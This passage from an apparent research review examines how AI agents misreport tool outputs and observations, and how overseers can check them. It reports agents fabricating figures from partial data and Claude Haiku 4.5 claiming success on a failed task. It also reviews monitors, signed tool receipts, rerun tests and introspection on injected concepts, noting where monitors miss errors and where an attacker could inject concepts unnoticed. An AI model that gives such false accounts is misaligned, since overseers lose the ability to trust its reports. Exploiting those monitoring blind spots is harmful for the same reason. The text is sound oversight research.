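| Script error | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
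| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |
| All faults | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

Partial data caused the most fabrication. In one case, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the problem, because in over a quarter of the runs with this fault, the output contained nothing the fault could degrade.

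Kaynar and colleagues call the cause silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data when it first receives them and builds on them. When the data were partial or garbled, the agent repeated the tool call at most once in 91% of runs. The agent in the sales example correctly reported the sum of the rows it had received but falsely claimed that these were all the rows. It made no mistake about where the figures came from, so better source monitoring would not have helped.

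In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool outputs that lacked the requested value. The model gave false reports for only 3.5% of truncated outputs. This appears to contradict the result for partial data, but the truncated outputs stopped before the value, so the gap was visible, whereas half a sales table can look complete. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", and zero when the tool reported an error.

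Agents in the other experiment still fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs after being refused permission, possibly because their tasks had several steps and other data they could use to build an answer. Sethi's team gave agents no other way to get the value.

### Checking answers against the tool record

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that gives the agent advice after errors and checks its final answer in up to four steps:

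- If the answer contains no checkable value, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- If the task calls for a sum, average or count, the monitor recalculates it from the rows the tools returned.
- If none of the answer's main values appears in any tool output, the monitor rejects the answer.
- For the remaining answers, a stronger model judges whether the agent has answered a different question.

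After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. But with partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The agent gets advice only after a visible error, and partial data doesn't produce one. The final check cannot help much, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows in the record.

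### Model errors, software faults and lies

A false report such as "the log shows a failed login" can have at least three causes. The model may have written what such a log usually contains. The software may have delivered the wrong log. Or the model may have registered that the log shows no failed login and lied about it.

| Cause | What the record shows | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The tool did not run, or its output does not support the claim | Checking claims against outputs |
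| Software fault | The model received something other than what the tool returned | Repairing the software |
| Lie | The same as for a model error | Evidence that the model had registered the truth |

To tell a model error from a software fault, an overseer needs a record of both what the tool returned and what the model received. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe agent hallucinations as errors that often arise within the agent's own processing.

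In the 462 runs, the model wrote an answer too early and the program accepted it. Gurram suggests that the program could stop the model after each action, or reject any final answer that follows an action it has not run. Qwen2.5-14B also called tools more often with an interface designed for tool calls (93.5% of runs) than with this program (61%).

None of these experiments shows that a model lied. Sethi and colleagues call the false reports "dishonest", but they define the term by the answer's content, not the model's intent. If a tool returns the unreadable value "#Zx!!" and the model gives that as the account balance, the answer counts as dishonest even though it repeats the tool's output exactly.

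Two results suggest that many of the errors occur because the agent doesn't notice a problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash accurately reported failures that the tool announced, even though a model that wanted to hide failures would have had the same reason to hide those. When Kaynar's team stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, probably because reasoning gives an agent a chance to spot bad data. Neither result rules out that an agent lied in a particular run.

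### Keep the raw sensor or tool record

The first step is to save the complete camera frames or tool outputs somewhere the agent cannot edit them. Without such a record, an overseer has little to check the agent's claims against.

A record is more useful if a program can match it to individual claims. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes software that creates a receipt for every tool call, listing the tool's name, the time, the number of results and the main facts. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model cannot forge one. In a test where Basu inserted errors into agents' answers, the software caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing. Errors that agents make themselves may be harder to catch.

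Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a valid citation or log may not support an agent's claim, because it may belong to another claim, another run or an older version of the source. They propose linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it and to the steps that produced the claim.

When an agent claims to have changed something, the overseer can compare the system before and after. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this with copies of workplace software. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files into a shared hub without documentation. It used the wrong function, received an empty response, and reported success. The comparison would show that the hub did not exist. The method also flags any change the task did not call for, but it cannot check a claim about something the agent only read.

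A record is also only as reliable as the sensor or tool that produced it. If someone swapped a photograph before the program saved it, the record will match the agent's false description.

### Compare the restated task with the original request

An agent may accurately report a tool's output and still give a wrong answer because the tool call was wrong. Gurram tested this by changing one detail in the agent's first tool call just before the tool ran, for example replacing London with Manchester in a weather query. Among runs in which the changed call went through without errors, 71.0% ended with a wrong answer, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. An overseer can't catch this error by checking the answer against the tool's output, since both give Manchester's weather, and has to compare the call with the user's request.

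The same comparison can reveal that an agent has misread its task. A person or a separate program should do the comparison using a stored copy of the request, because a model whose reading of the request has changed will check its work against the changed reading. Ou injected both a false topic and a self-check into a model in the same way, and the model did not recover the true topic in any of 24 attempts. Warnings in the prompt mostly failed too.

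A correct restatement is weaker evidence than a wrong one, since Ou's models often did the wrong task even after quoting something close to the real request. The overseer also needs to compare the finished work with the request. This is easy when the result is a haiku about the wrong topic, but hard when the task has no checkable answer. With robots, systems such as SEAL can compare each movement with the plan, but the plan may rest on a false observation.

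### Rerun with the input blanked or replaced

If an agent describes a scan, the overseer can remove the scan and ask again. A confident description of the missing scan shows that the agent can produce such reports without evidence. The same test works for tool calls if the overseer replaces the recorded output with an empty one.

A single rerun is hard to interpret because a model's answers vary. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing many answers given with the image to many given without it, and treating the model as not using the image if its answers hardly change. This tests how the model handles a type of question. For a particular answer, Ben-Levi and colleagues note that matching responses with and without the image are only indirect evidence that the model didn't use it. The model may have read the image correctly the first time and guessed correctly the second.

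An overseer can test whether an agent's report depends on its input by replacing the input with one that has a different correct answer. For example, if an agent reports three unpaid invoices, the overseer can change the tool's output to show five and run the agent again. If the agent still reports three, it is not using the output.

Rerunning an agent to check its reported observations misses false content that depends on the input, such as an error caused by an imperceptibly altered picture. If the agent can take actions, a rerun could also repeat them, for example by sending an email twice. Replaying saved tool outputs in an isolated copy of the system avoids this repetition.

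### Ask for a free description as well as yes-or-no answers

The overseer should ask the agent to describe what it observed before asking about particular objects. In the caption experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, injected objects affected captions far more than they affected answers to direct questions. A direct question also requires the overseer to guess which object to ask about.

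The two kinds of question work best together. If an agent's description mentions a dog but the agent then denies that there is one, someone should look at the picture. Agreement between the answers is less informative, because a model may confirm its own mistake, and both answers may omit a real object that the model missed.

### Ask about content and source separately

An agent can name the right content and give the wrong source, so "What did you find?" and "Where did you find it?" should be separate questions. Basu's system asks the model to label each claim in its answer, and a program then checks each kind of claim differently:

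- If the agent says that Alice sent three emails, the count must match the receipt.
- If it says that Alice seems worried, the label should be "inference", and the program can confirm only that the emails exist.
- If it says that there were no emails, the tool must have returned an empty result.
- If it cites a web page, the agent must have opened that page.

Models supplied the labels in about 85–92% of cases. The system cautiously treats an answer without labels as having no evidence, so it will flag some accurate answers.

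The overseer should also vary the order of the questions, using a fresh copy of the conversation each time so that one answer doesn't influence the next. Gemma-3-27B never identified an injected thought when the question about injections came before the one about the picture. If the agent names a different source when the order changes, the overseer should treat the source as unknown. A consistent answer may still be wrong, since the model often reported visual concepts injected at the image positions as things it saw, and almost never as injected.

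### Use a second sensor or an independent model

Checking a second source can catch some errors that don't show up in the original record. A second camera can reveal that someone altered the first camera's images, and a separate count of the rows in a database can reveal that a query returned only half of them. For agents that cite web pages, Basu's system reopens each page and compares it with the claim. It caught 78.4% of invented addresses.

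The more often a second model repeats the first one's mistakes, the less it helps as a check. Suppose each of two models reports a cup that isn't there in 5% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both will do so in 0.25% of scenes. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the figure is 2.5%. Two models with the same image encoder are probably closer to the second case.

A second model that checks the agent also needs its own evidence. An early version of Kaynar's monitor only asked a model whether the agent's answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

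### How little a denial shows

The easiest check is to ask the agent whether anything unusual has happened to it. How much an overseer can learn from the answer depends on how often the agent reports real alterations and how often it gives false alarms.

Assume a 10% chance that someone has altered the model's visual state. This figure is for illustration only, as no one has measured how often it happens. Assume also that the model reports 2% of alterations, the upper end of the range for visual concepts injected at layer 21, and gives false alarms 0.3% of the time. In 1,000 cases, there are then 100 alterations, and the model reports nothing unusual in 98 of them. It also reports nothing unusual in about 897 of the 900 cases without an alteration. The chance of an alteration after a denial is

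0.10 × 0.98 / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.997) ≈ 9.8%

The denial lowers the chance by less than 0.2 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for two higher detection rates from the experiments with Gemma-3-27B.

| Condition behind the detection rate | Alterations reported | Chance of an alteration after "nothing unusual" | Chance of an alteration after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual concept injected at the image positions | 2% | 9.8% | 43% |
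| Concept injected during the answer, with a real object in view | 15.3% | 8.6% | 85% |
| Concept injected during the answer, with a gray image | 44.7% | 5.8% | 94% |

Even at the highest reporting rate, more than half of the original risk remains. That rate was measured with a blank picture and a prompt that told the model about injected thoughts, so an agent at work would probably report injections less often. An attacker who wanted the agent to see a false object would also have reason to inject it at the image positions, where the model almost never reports an injection.

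Asking the model repeatedly would not solve the problem. If it reports 2% of alterations, ten denials in a row would lower the chance that an alteration occurred only to about 8.6%, even if the answers were independent. In practice, a model that misses an alteration once will probably miss it again.

A report of an alteration is far more informative than a denial, but only when false alarms are rare. The 0.3% rate is based on only three false alarms. If the true rate were 1%, the 43% in the first row would fall to 18%. Gemma-3-27B's reports would be almost useless with the reworded prompt that led it to give false alarms for most object pictures.

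### What checking costs and why asking still helps

These checks vary widely in the time, computation and money they require. Basu's receipts add less than 15 milliseconds to each answer, while opening web pages again adds 200–500 milliseconds. Kaynar's monitor called a stronger model an average of 6.4 times per run, in runs where the agent took about 11 steps. Rerunning a task with a blank input roughly doubles the computation, and a second camera costs money and needs maintenance.

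Checks can also prevent correct work. With Kaynar's monitor, the share of runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly also fell by 5.7 points. Fast checks may be no better than chance at picking out wrong answers. Gurram tested a monitor that took only seven millionths of a second per run and withheld suspicious-looking answers. It withheld 186 of GPT-4o-mini's answers to verifiable tasks. Without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong, but withholding the same number of answers at random would have included about 130 tasks it got wrong.

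It makes sense to keep records all the time and save the checks that take the most work for claims that lead to irreversible actions, such as deleting data or treating a patient. Random checks on other claims would show how often the agent is wrong when nothing looks suspicious.

Asking the agent is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and can change what the agent does. Sethi and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to begin each answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value. False reports fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. When the model declared a failure, the rest of the answer was an honest report more than 99.6% of the time. When it omitted the line, it fabricated an answer almost half the time, so a program can treat a missing line as a warning too.

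The wording matters, and so does what the model can detect. Kaynar's team told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it stayed at about 40% when data was partial, because the agents did not detect that anything was missing. The status line works on failures that the model can read in the tool's output, so its success is little evidence of whether a model can report changes to its own activations.

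Text models sometimes detect an injection internally and then deny it, so better prompts or training may make their reports more useful. Until then, an operator can let the agent pause its work by reporting a problem, and keep running the other checks even when it reports no problems.
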